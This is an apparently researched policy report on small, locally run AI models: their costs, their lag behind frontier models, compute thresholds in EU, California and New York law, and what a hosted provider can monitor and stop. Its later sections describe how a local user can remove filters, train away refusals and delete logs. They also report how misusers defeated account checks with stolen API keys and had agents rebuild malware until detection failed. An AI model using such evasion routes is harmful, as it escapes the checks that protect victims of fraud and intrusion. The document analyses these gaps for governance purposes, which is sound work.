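
| How the model runs | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Small model on a rented RTX 5090, thousands of queries | $0.006 |
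| Gaming cards shared by a small company, with hardware | $0.02–0.09 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, hosted | $0.08 |
| Muse Glimmer for one user, electricity only | $0.08–0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, hosted | $1.25 |
| Muse Glimmer for one user, with a new card | $1.70–5.30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, hosted | $4.50 |

These models differ in quality, so the rows show only rough orders of magnitude. Someone who already owns a gaming card pays less per token than OpenAI charges for its cheapest GPT-5.4 model, but buying a card for occasional use saves little or nothing.

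Published comparisons tend to favour local hardware because they assume heavy use. Knoop and Holtmann find that a card pays for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, or 347 tokens a second around the clock. Without speculative decoding, Muse Glimmer could write at most 6.5 million tokens a day for one user. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) compares the cost of the hardware with the hosted price of every token it could produce during working hours, even if nobody needs them all.

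Steady automated work does meet that assumption. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* looked at a system that classifies 100,000 sensor readings a day. GPT-5.4 mini would cost $32.10 a day, while a small Microsoft model on an old laptop graphics card would use $0.064 of electricity. Most of the GPT-5.4 mini bill is for processing the prompts, since each answer is about one token long.

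Servers also use energy more efficiently. For *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested the same models on local and data-centre chips and measured accuracy divided by power. The data-centre chips scored at least 1.4 times higher, even though they handled only one query at a time. A busy provider can process many users' queries together, which should widen the gap.

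The same study found that sending easy queries to a local model and hard ones to a server could cut energy, computation and cost by 60–80%, compared with sending everything to a large hosted model. Much of that saving probably comes from using a smaller model rather than from running it locally, so a provider could get some of it by keeping both models on its own servers.

### Why people run models locally anyway

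For an app developer, the total cost may matter less than who pays it. If the app uses a hosted model, the developer pays for every query. If the model runs on the customer's phone, the customer has already paid for the hardware and also pays for the electricity. PrismML makes this argument for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task. It puts the extra cost of a hundred-step task at zero, which is true for the developer, although the task still drains the customer's battery.

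This reason to make models small matters more for oversight than a provider's wish to cut its own costs, because the developer saves the money only if the model runs outside the provider's servers.

Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends the model for personal assistants, coding and analysing documents, where prompts may contain things the user doesn't want to send to anyone. Knoop and Holtmann point to small companies that handle sensitive data under European privacy law or American health rules. *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026) adds that a local model keeps working without an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal.

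Local models are useful only if their answers are good enough. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated how often they are, using about a million questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts. An ordinary chat answer counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. For questions with a known answer, the model's answer had to be correct. Local models succeeded on 88.7% of chat and reasoning questions.

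That figure assumes the user has many local models and always picks the best one for the question. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 71.4% across the four sets of questions, but it needs a laptop with far more memory than most. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.5%, and Qwen3-4B, which would fit on a phone, averaged 49.6%. All of these are single questions, and agents' work is usually harder. Even so, a small model from 2025 could handle about half of what people asked, and the best local models had improved by about a third on chat and about half on reasoning since 2023.

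### How long frontier performance takes to arrive

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models, the best available at a given time, with open-weight models that fit on a single RTX 5090. It found that the smaller models reached the same scores 6 to 12 months later. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 31 billion parameters, scored 53 in July 2025, just under eight months later.

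Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer than benchmarks suggest. One example in its data is Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, about 11 months after a closed model first did. On MMLU-Pro, a broader set of exam questions, it scored 52%, which Claude 3 Opus had comfortably beaten 17 months earlier. Tuning could explain the difference, as could the difficulty of storing facts in 4 billion parameters. Either way, a single benchmark can make a small model look much closer to the frontier than it is.

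Newer estimates of the delay mostly concern open models of any size. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months between January and May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This was equivalent to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka put the delay at 93 days on 3 December 2026, when the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had been 64 days a month earlier, when that model's weights became public. The number grows daily until a better open model comes out, so estimates from different dates can differ even if the trend hasn't changed.

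Open models are further behind in some areas. Epoch AI put the lag in cyber tasks at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and at about 7 months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

Most of these models are far too large for personal hardware. Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, the entire memory of eleven of the largest MacBooks. The four-month delay therefore applies to companies and well-funded groups with servers, and someone with a gaming card has to wait longer.

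Epoch AI's 2026 scores allow a rough update of the delay for models that fit on a single graphics card. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in February 2026, would take up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits. Its hosted version scored 145 on the Capabilities Index, close to the 147 that OpenAI's o3 scored in April 2025, so the delay was about ten months. This estimate is very uncertain because the plausible range for the Qwen model, 141 to 151, covers most of a year's progress.

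The delay is similar when measured on a single test. In Meta's comparison, Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, scored 85.7% on GPQA Diamond. xAI's Grok 4 had scored 87% on the same questions about nine months before that release. Both delays are within Epoch AI's original range, so the delay for a single graphics card doesn't seem to have changed much.

Forecasters assume this will continue. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects that in roughly 18 months one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as the large open-weight model GLM 5.2. Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, extends the trends to ordinary laptops, assuming the laptops themselves don't improve. The dates are for matching the frontier's benchmark scores, and Pateder adds 6 to 12 months for matching it in real work.

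## Which models training-compute thresholds reach

Models that fit on a single graphics card now match the test scores of frontier systems from about a year earlier. Any legal duty to check them for dangerous abilities depends mostly on their training compute. In the EU, California and New York, the heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, well above what developers have typically used to train models for personal hardware.

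### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | The Commission can designate others | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | "Large" developers have revenue above $500 million | Signed September 2025 |
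| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue test | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | None listed | Revoked |

The AI Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. At the lower level, providers have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The upper level covers models "with systemic risk", whose providers also have to evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

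The Act gives no compute figure for the lower level. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative figure of 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission considers typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. A model that only transcribes speech stays outside the rules even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually capable model below 10²³ FLOP can fall under them.

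The obligations that apply above 10²³ FLOP do little to prevent misuse. A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. The developer must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training content, but neither requires testing what the model can do.

At the upper level, Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training ends. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not that safeguards make it safe.

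The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A model below the threshold that does not already match the most advanced models can come under the heavier duties only through designation.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept the thresholds. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave 10²³ FLOP as the current figure in July, and Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) listed 10²⁵ as in force in September.

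California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and also smaller models distilled from them. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* put the minimum compute cost for a distilled model at $5 million. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million condition, so New York's definition now follows California's.

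The lost clause would have missed most of these models anyway. If a data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens. At that rate, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would have cost about $0.8 million.

At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations until its revocation. Ansari lists no federal replacement.

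### How many tokens it takes to cross the line

The 6ND rule gives the number of training tokens at which a model of a given size reaches each threshold:

| Parameters | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1,667 trillion | 16,667 trillion |
| 8 billion | 2.1 trillion | 208 trillion | 2,083 trillion |
| 30 billion | 0.56 trillion | 56 trillion | 556 trillion |
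| 70 billion | 0.24 trillion | 24 trillion | 238 trillion |
| 405 billion | 0.04 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

Real models are spread widely across this range. The compute figures in the next table for Qwen2.5-32B and the three largest entries are Epoch AI's estimates. Those for the gpt-oss models come from Ruiloba Portilla, who used Epoch AI estimates. The other figures come from the 6ND rule, using active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

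| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 0.07% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 3% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 5.3 × 10²³ | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Llama 3-8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 49% |
| Llama 3-70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 79% |
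| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 180% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

Liquid AI trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for phones on 28 trillion tokens, which took it past 10²³ FLOP, the lower EU threshold. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but reaches 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP after 36 trillion tokens. The lower threshold therefore covers most of the small models that people use, while the upper one covers none of the small models in the table.

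Kimi K2 needs a data centre but is also below the upper threshold, because the estimate counts only its active parameters. The Commission's guidelines use total parameters in the 6ND formula, but only for models that use all their parameters for every token. A model can therefore be below the threshold and still be too large to run at home.

These estimates are approximate. Epoch AI's figure for Llama 3-70B is a quarter higher than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the rule gives. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30%, which is enough to leave some doubt about whether this model exceeds the threshold.

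The gap between home hardware and the EU threshold is narrower than the table suggests. An ordinary model trained on 38 trillion tokens, as many as LFM2.5-8B-A1B, reaches the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP at 44 billion parameters. A good 4-bit build of that model, at 5.3 bits per parameter, would take up 29 gigabytes and just fit on an RTX 5090. Reaching California's threshold with the same amount of text would require 440 billion parameters.

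### Overtraining raises training compute

For a given model quality, the trend towards small, heavily trained models makes compute thresholds harder for developers to avoid. A smaller model needs so many extra tokens to match a larger one that its total training compute is higher.

A Chinchilla-optimal model with 204 billion parameters and 4.1 trillion training tokens takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, half the EU threshold. To save on inference, its developer might want the same quality from a model 30% of the size. Under the corrected Chinchilla exponents, this 61-billion-parameter model needs 8.7 times as many tokens, or about 35 trillion, and 2.6 times the compute. Training it therefore takes 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so only the smaller model exceeds the threshold.

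Developers make this calculation when they plan their models. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) derives the extra compute in the same way, by holding the loss fixed and varying model size, and applies it to the Celerity family of models.

If the developer has a fixed training budget instead, overtraining leaves the compute unchanged and produces a somewhat worse model than the same compute could have produced. So in either case, overtraining doesn't allow more capability under the threshold, though better algorithms, distillation and extra inference can.

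### Algorithmic progress

Better data, designs and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates the reduction at about sixfold a year, and some estimates are higher. With a sixfold reduction each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year, 10²⁴ after about 15 months and 2.8 × 10²³ after two years.

The date depends heavily on how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. A tenfold reduction takes 25 months at threefold a year and 12 months at tenfold a year. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord cites a 2024 Epoch AI figure that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about fourfold a year. That figure includes the effect of faster chips, which make each FLOP cheaper without reducing the number needed, so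 the number of FLOP would have fallen more slowly.

Even when the training compute needed for a given capability falls, some models may be too small to reach it. A heavily overtrained model uses its training compute inefficiently, so it reaches that capability later than a larger model would. But Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B matched OpenAI's o1 on one test index within eight months. It has about 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at only 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifteenth of the EU threshold.

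The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not treat this as a fixed standard. As the frontier advances, a small model that equals the best system of two years ago no longer qualifies for the upper level of regulation on capability. A moving standard makes sense for finding new kinds of risk, but it makes less sense for an ability such as helping someone make a weapon, which is just as dangerous after better models appear.

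California's legislature acknowledged in the findings attached to SB 53 that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require more legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Distillation, synthetic data and modified models

A distilled model's own 6ND estimate leaves out the compute used to train and run its teacher, but the EU counts some of this. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider checking a model against the 10²⁵ threshold has to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including any data it threw away. It can leave out the compute used to train the teacher and the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly available. (For a model below the systemic-risk level, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts.)

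This can make a large difference. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written privately by Llama 3.1-405B:

| Compute | FLOP | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Writing one trillion tokens | 8.1 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Writing ten trillion and keeping the best tenth | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes, instead of the row above |
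| Training the 405-billion-parameter teacher | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |

With strict selection, the total is 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Slightly stricter selection would push a model that fits on a laptop over it. But the developer could stop counting the compute that produced the synthetic text by publishing that text. If the teacher is a closed model, the developer would have to guess its size to estimate that compute.

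The guidelines are less clear about distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. They exclude only the compute used to train the teacher. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, so the compute used to run the teacher probably counts.

A developer can also make a small model by cutting parameters out of a large one and training the remainder further. The guidelines are stricter here, because the developer must count the compute used to train any existing weights the model starts from. A developer that cuts down its own 405-billion-parameter model must therefore count the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train it, but wouldn't have to if it trained a new model on the large model's outputs, even if the two small models were equally capable. A provider's later versions of a model also count as the same model,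 so a quantized copy should too.

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

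For Llama 3-8B, a third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens of extra training. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1/500,000 of that. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The Commission says it made the limit relative because a given modification takes less compute on a smaller model, and because a single absolute limit would treat models of different sizes unequally. Neither reason has much to do with danger, and someone who fine-tuned a small model on a rare and harmful skill would have no duties as a provider.

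### Ord's case that inference undermines thresholds

A model can also do better on a hard task by reasoning for longer or making more attempts, and none of that compute counts as training. Ord argues that this could break the whole approach. He uses a rule of thumb in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

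A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then have an effective exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Someone could use this much inference for a few important tasks even if it was far too expensive for everyday use.

The main limit Ord saw was that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference. He thought this limit was rising quickly, and pointed to OpenAI's o3, which had used 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest o1 model on a set of visual puzzles without reaching a plateau. He expected the largest gains in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, and in work that takes people a long time.

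Adding inference compute to the threshold would be awkward because a developer knows how much compute it used to train a model, but the amount used for inference depends on the user and the task. The law would have to regulate uses as well as models. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, though he thinks this would make the rules more complicated and less clear.

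### What the data show

Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument on published benchmark results. He grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used to complete a test, then averaged the best scores in each group.

From the results on GPQA Diamond, he estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). However, the token counts he gives, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the increase in inference was about tenfold.

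These figures are all consistent with Ord's rule. If ten times the inference replaces 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, replacing one full order takes 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times the inference. Under the lower figures, inference is an even better substitute for training than he assumed.

They may also overstate the inference compute required, because Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens rather than FLOP. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller. If it has about a third of the parameters, as Chinchilla scaling would suggest, 14 times as many tokens take only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, and 25 times as many take about 8 times. Overtraining by itself lowers the inference compute needed for this substitution, since it reduces the compute per token.

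The shape of the curves is evidence against Ord's larger claim. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores rose more slowly as models used more tokens, and eventually levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute also did better at any given number of tokens. Replacing one order of magnitude of training compute with more tokens therefore seems realistic, but his data don't support replacing three, which would take 2,700 to 15,600 times as many tokens at the rates above.

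The number of tokens a model can use before its scores stop improving seems to be rising. Newer models had higher limits on competition mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, but Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in how much each extra token helps. He also cites an estimate that on some tests, a model not trained to reason would need ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale.

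His data are thin for such a broad question. The tests are mostly in science and mathematics, and the training compute of most closed models is a guess. Each group mixes models from different developers and dates, so some of the difference between groups may come from better methods. He looked only at single runs and left repeated sampling with filtering for later work. That method is the most likely to use thousands of times more compute, but it depends on a reliable way to pick the right answer.

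### Whether downloaded weights become less useful

Ord draws a more reassuring conclusion for open-weight models. If a model needs a huge amount of inference to perform impressively, anyone who downloads it has to pay for that inference. Its weights are therefore worth less to users than those of an equally capable model that gained its ability in training, and they are less dangerous in the hands of someone with little hardware. The same applies to stolen weights.

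Local speeds give an idea of how much protection this offers. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens and a user wants to use 10,000 times as many, or 10 million, on a hard question. Muse Glimmer on an RTX 5090, at about 75 tokens a second, would need 37 hours and at most about $2.60 of electricity. With speculative decoding it would need 12 hours. A patient person could do that for one important question. A task with a hundred such steps would take five months, or seven weeks with speculative decoding, so Ord's point is much stronger for long projects than for single answers.

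A graphics card can work on many separate attempts at once, so they go faster than one long chain of reasoning. The small model in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* reached 17,700 tokens a second on the same card, a rate at which 10 million tokens take under ten minutes. Lack of hardware therefore protects less against work that a model can split into independent attempts and check automatically than against work that it has to do in sequence.

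Ord also assumed that inference would grow while training stayed near GPT-4's level. Since then, small models have become much better at a fixed cost per token. A user with one graphics card can't match a data centre, but can do considerably more than in early 2025.

### Fixed thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, objects to compute thresholds altogether. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and risk doesn't rise steadily with compute, so a fixed number of FLOP can't separate dangerous models from safe ones. Such a threshold also doesn't account for abilities that depend on how people use a model after training.

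Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, and want to use it only as a first filter to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Ansari takes this view, calling thresholds necessary but not sufficient. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and lets providers argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP does not pose systemic risk.

This is a good answer for models that the filter catches unnecessarily, since a closer review can clear them, but a weaker one for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to review. In the EU, the Commission could fill this gap by designating such a model, but it would first have to notice it, and an open-weight model may have spread widely by then.

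Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who want to keep thresholds, looked for ways around them. Ansari lists the four they identified, and the EU guidelines now deal with some of them:

| Way around the threshold | Treatment under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a smaller existing model | Counts if the provider does it; another developer has duties only above the one-third limit |
| Reusing parts of existing models | The original training of the reused weights counts |
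| Expanding an existing model | The original training of the reused weights counts |
| Using more inference than is optimal | Does not count |

The guidelines thus close much of the gap for models built from old weights, but not for extra inference. California's law also counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In separate work, Ansari, Pistillo and other co-authors accept that thresholds need to be combined with capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

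Another option is to update the threshold. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP figure or add benchmarks to it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend regular reviews with expert advice in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research service. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities. By April, tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

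The two problems call for opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it would keep the number of regulated models manageable as training budgets grow, but would leave small models even further below it. Lowering it would reach more small models, partly because overtraining increases their training compute. An ordinary model trained on 38 trillion tokens passes 10²⁴ FLOP at only 4.4 billion parameters, so Ord's second threshold would cover many of the most heavily trained models that run on laptops.

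The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes even lower limits. According to Ruiloba Portilla, training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and oversight, while training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP would be prohibited. Of the twelve models in the table above, six were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and only MNN-Pocket-0.3B was trained with less than 10²². Limits that low would bring makers of phone models under the same system as the largest AI companies. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold each year, in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP models with about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP.

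## What a provider can watch and stop, and what is lost on a user's own machine

Few models that run on personal hardware reach the compute thresholds where the strictest legal duties begin, so most of their oversight has to happen during use. A provider that hosts a model can check a request at several points, but most of those checks are lost when the model runs on a user's laptop.

Suppose a fraudster wants a program that tries a list of stolen passwords on an online shop's login page.

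### One request through a hosted service

The provider first checks the account. Large providers link each request to a customer and limit how much each customer can use. Ansari, who collected their documentation in May 2026, reports that Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute on its lowest usage tier and 4,000 on its fourth. Anthropic also asks some customers for identity documents. By checking accounts, a provider can catch a banned customer or a sudden jump in use, but it can't distinguish a customer from a thief who has stolen the customer's API key, the code that software sends with each request to identify itself.

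Next, an input filter reads the prompt and will probably flag a request that mentions stolen passwords. But the fraudster can claim to be testing the security of their own shop, which is an ordinary job, and the filter can't check that claim.

The model may then refuse. If it answers, an output filter checks the answer and can block a harmful program even if the prompt looked harmless. Even on a hosted service, some of the filtering depends on the app's developer. Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers, but OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers can call before or after the model, and Amazon sells a configurable filter. Google lets developers adjust how strictly it filters four kinds of content, but they can't switch off its filter for child sexual abuse material.

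The provider also keeps a log. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. OpenAI can approve a customer for "zero data retention", which leaves later reviewers with much less to examine.

With a log, staff can look at many requests together. The fraudster could ask for one piece of code that reads a list, another that fills in a web form, and another that changes the internet address between attempts. Each has lawful uses, and only the combination reveals the plan. Staff can also notice when ten accounts work from the same list. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, so an outside complaint can also start an investigation.

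Finally, the provider can slow down, suspend or close the account. It can also warn the shop, other AI companies or the police.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) illustrates how much a provider can learn about people who misuse its models. It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007, made up of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organisations and took student data from an education company. It also ran AI agents around the clock to search security products for unknown flaws, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Other agents mapped the networks of foreign governments.

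Many of these requests would look innocent on their own, since security researchers also take software apart to find flaws. The activity was harder to explain as legitimate when viewed across sessions, because the group carried lists of targets and stolen passwords from one to the next. Anthropic could reconstruct the operation because the requests went through its servers. It banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

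The report also shows that stolen API keys can defeat account checks. One hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account check pointed to the wrong customer in both cases, although Anthropic could still see what the attackers were asking Claude to do.

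Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it found through automated safeguards and investigations. It then used what it learned to update its classifiers, the models that flag suspicious use, so a case that investigators work out by hand can improve the automatic checks on everyone's later requests.

### The same request on a laptop

Now suppose the fraudster downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

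| Step | What happens to it on a laptop |
|---|---|
| Account check | Disappears, though the download site may have a record of the download |
| Input and output filters | Can run on the laptop, but the user can remove them |
| The model's own refusals | Stay in the file unless the user trains them away |
| Log | Exists only if the software keeps one, and the user can delete it |
| Review across accounts | Disappears, because nobody holds the records of many users |
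| Suspension | Disappears |
| Report to others | Falls to victims and other companies that notice something |

Some of the oversight moves to companies that never see the prompt. An app store can reject or remove an app that runs a model, which makes the app harder to find but reveals little about what any one person does with it. The operating system can require the user's permission before a program reads their files or controls the screen, and security software may recognise the finished password program as malicious. On a laptop, though, the owner can usually override both the permission requirement and the security software.

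The shop has the best chance of stopping this fraud. It can see thousands of failed logins, and it can then block the address they come from or ask customers for a second code. These measures work equally well wherever the model runs. A local model may also leave traces elsewhere. If the user connects it to a search engine, for example, the search company sees the queries.

These outside defences help only when a request leads to action on someone else's system. If a user asks how to make a poison, there may be no website operator who could notice anything before the harm happens. Attackers can also learn to evade the defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic could cut the group off because it used Claude, but nobody could have done so if the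 agents had run on the group's own machines.

### Cloud companies, company servers and phones

A cloud company that serves an open-weight model through its own API can carry out every step in the hosted sequence in the provider's place. It can also add its own filters. Google, for example, scans for suspected child abuse material in images sent to the Anthropic models it hosts, separately from Anthropic's own filtering. But several companies can host the same open model, so a user who loses one account can look for a more lenient host.

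A cloud company can see less when a customer rents a bare machine and installs a model on it. The company knows who pays and how heavily the machine is used, but the prompts don't normally pass through a separate service that it runs. It can still shut the machine down if someone complains.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can log and filter what its staff ask, and close an employee's access. It may oversee them better than a distant provider could, because it knows each person's job. But it sees only its own users, so it can't spot patterns across many organisations. If the company itself is misusing the model, no one else is in a position to stop it.

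The maker of a closed model built into a phone chooses the filters, decides which apps can use the model and can correct or withdraw it through a software update. The user has no public copy of the weights to retrain. But if prompts stay on the phone, the maker has no log to review and can't connect one suspicious user with another. Updates also arrive only when a phone connects and installs them, so withdrawing a model takes longer than it would on a server.

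### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's paper, from September 2026, is the broadest attempt here to list what oversight of running models could consist of. It covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is truthful, and seven for enforcing rules. Ansari rated how ready each one is:

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider has the technical component in production | 15 | Output filters |
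| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or expansion | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside a secure part of a chip |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | No provider has put it into production | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses, as a tool of oversight |

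The ratings draw on research papers and on documentation from four commercial providers. Ansari examined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail and Amazon more briefly. When sources disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari took the more cautious view.

A rating of "currently deployable" means only that the technical component is on the market, not that a regulator could rely on it. Reports of capability tests count as deployable, for instance, but none of the providers offers cryptographic proof that the results are genuine, so an outsider has to trust whoever wrote the report.

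A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Ansari warns against reading much into either figure because seven is a very small sample. The second rater was more cautious on both disputed mechanisms, which are among the fifteen, so using those ratings would reduce the count to thirteen.

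Ansari assessed the twenty mechanisms against four kinds of adversary (the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user and someone who fine-tunes it), each at three levels of capability. Ansari judged thirteen mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. None was adequate against a state that deploys a model itself, and only three were partly effective.

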